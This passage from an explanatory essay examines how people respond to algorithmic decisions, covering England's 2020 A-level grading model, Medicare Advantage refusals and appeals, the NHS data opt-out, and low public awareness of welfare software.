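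The candidates also differed from their rivals in far more than their use of AI. Someone who voted against VIC may have liked the incumbent, thought the campaign a stunt, or wanted a mayor who knew about local services. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need pairs of similar candidates with the same policies and publicity, where only one in each pair promised to follow an AI system. An experiment could provide this more easily than an election, but the winner would not actually govern the participants.

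### The A-level algorithm

The clearest case of people rejecting an algorithm in practice is the 2020 grading of England's A-levels, the school-leaving exams that determine most university places. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their estimates would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Ofqual, the exams regulator, therefore used a statistical model to keep grades close to those of earlier years.

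For each subject, the model started with the grades that a school's pupils had received in the previous three years. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose 30 pupils at a school took chemistry, and 10 per cent of its chemistry pupils had usually received an A or better. If the new group's earlier results were similar, the top three would get at least an A. A pupil ranked fifth would get a B, even if her teachers had predicted an A and she would have earned it in the exam.

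Ofqual's model used each pupil's rank, but the number of As available depended mainly on how earlier pupils at the school had done. Strong pupils at schools with weak past results were most at risk of an unfairly low grade. In very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates unchanged because there were too few past results to be reliable. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

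Pupils received their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had estimated, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. Over the following days, pupils demonstrated in London and other cities, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August the government dropped the model and gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Ofqual's chief regulator and the education department's top civil servant both left their posts soon afterwards, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed for another year.

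Ministers faced other pressure besides the demonstrations. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the English results, lawyers were preparing challenges, and members of the governing party had complained. Under the official appeals process, pupils could not appeal for themselves and schools could do so only on narrow grounds. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but withdrew them within hours.

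This mass rejection was partly about the results. If the model had raised 39 per cent of grades and lowered 2 per cent, far fewer people would have marched, however crudely it used past results. When the government reversed its decision, nobody's grade fell, and the main drawback, a shortage of places on popular courses, affected universities and some later applicants. The calm that followed therefore does not show that pupils thought teachers graded more fairly than the model.

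The protest succeeded within four days because the harm was unusually visible. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades on the same morning, and many could find out what their teachers had predicted. They could compare results with friends, and their parents and teachers supported them. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, reached people one at a time over four years, and many recipients could not know that the same calculation had produced debts for thousands of others.

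### Appeals, opt-outs and silence

Most people do not appeal against a decision even when they have a good chance of winning, so appeals, like protests, can miss objections. In 2023 the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans in the United States refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed against fewer than 12 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 per cent of those. Only some of the refusals involved software. The cases appealed were probably stronger than average, so most of the other refusals may have been correct, but probably not everyone who stayed silent agreed with the decision.

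Opting out takes less effort than protesting, and people do it in large numbers if they hear that they can. In 2021 the English health service planned to collect patients' records from family doctors for research and planning. After campaigners and newspapers publicised the plan, more than a million people opted out in about a month, and the government postponed it. They objected to the use of their data rather than to automated decisions, so the case shows only how quickly people can refuse once a plan is publicised. People who claim benefits seldom have such a choice. Even where they can ask for a person to intervene, as in Britain, a count of these requests would leave out anyone who did not know that software had made the decision.

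Many people may not know that AI is used to assess benefits, since only 18 per cent of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had heard of it. A lack of protest about welfare software in Britain may therefore mean that people accept it, that it works well, or that they do not know it exists. An agency could begin to separate these explanations by telling every claimant when software has influenced a decision and recording whether complaints rise.

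All of this evidence could include Ms Hart and still give the wrong impression of her views. If her refusal letter did not mention the payroll record, she might not appeal, and the council would count her among the tenants who accepted its decision. She might tell a pollster in the same week that AI should never decide who gets help with rent. At the next election she might vote for the councillors who bought the software, because they also kept her local library open.
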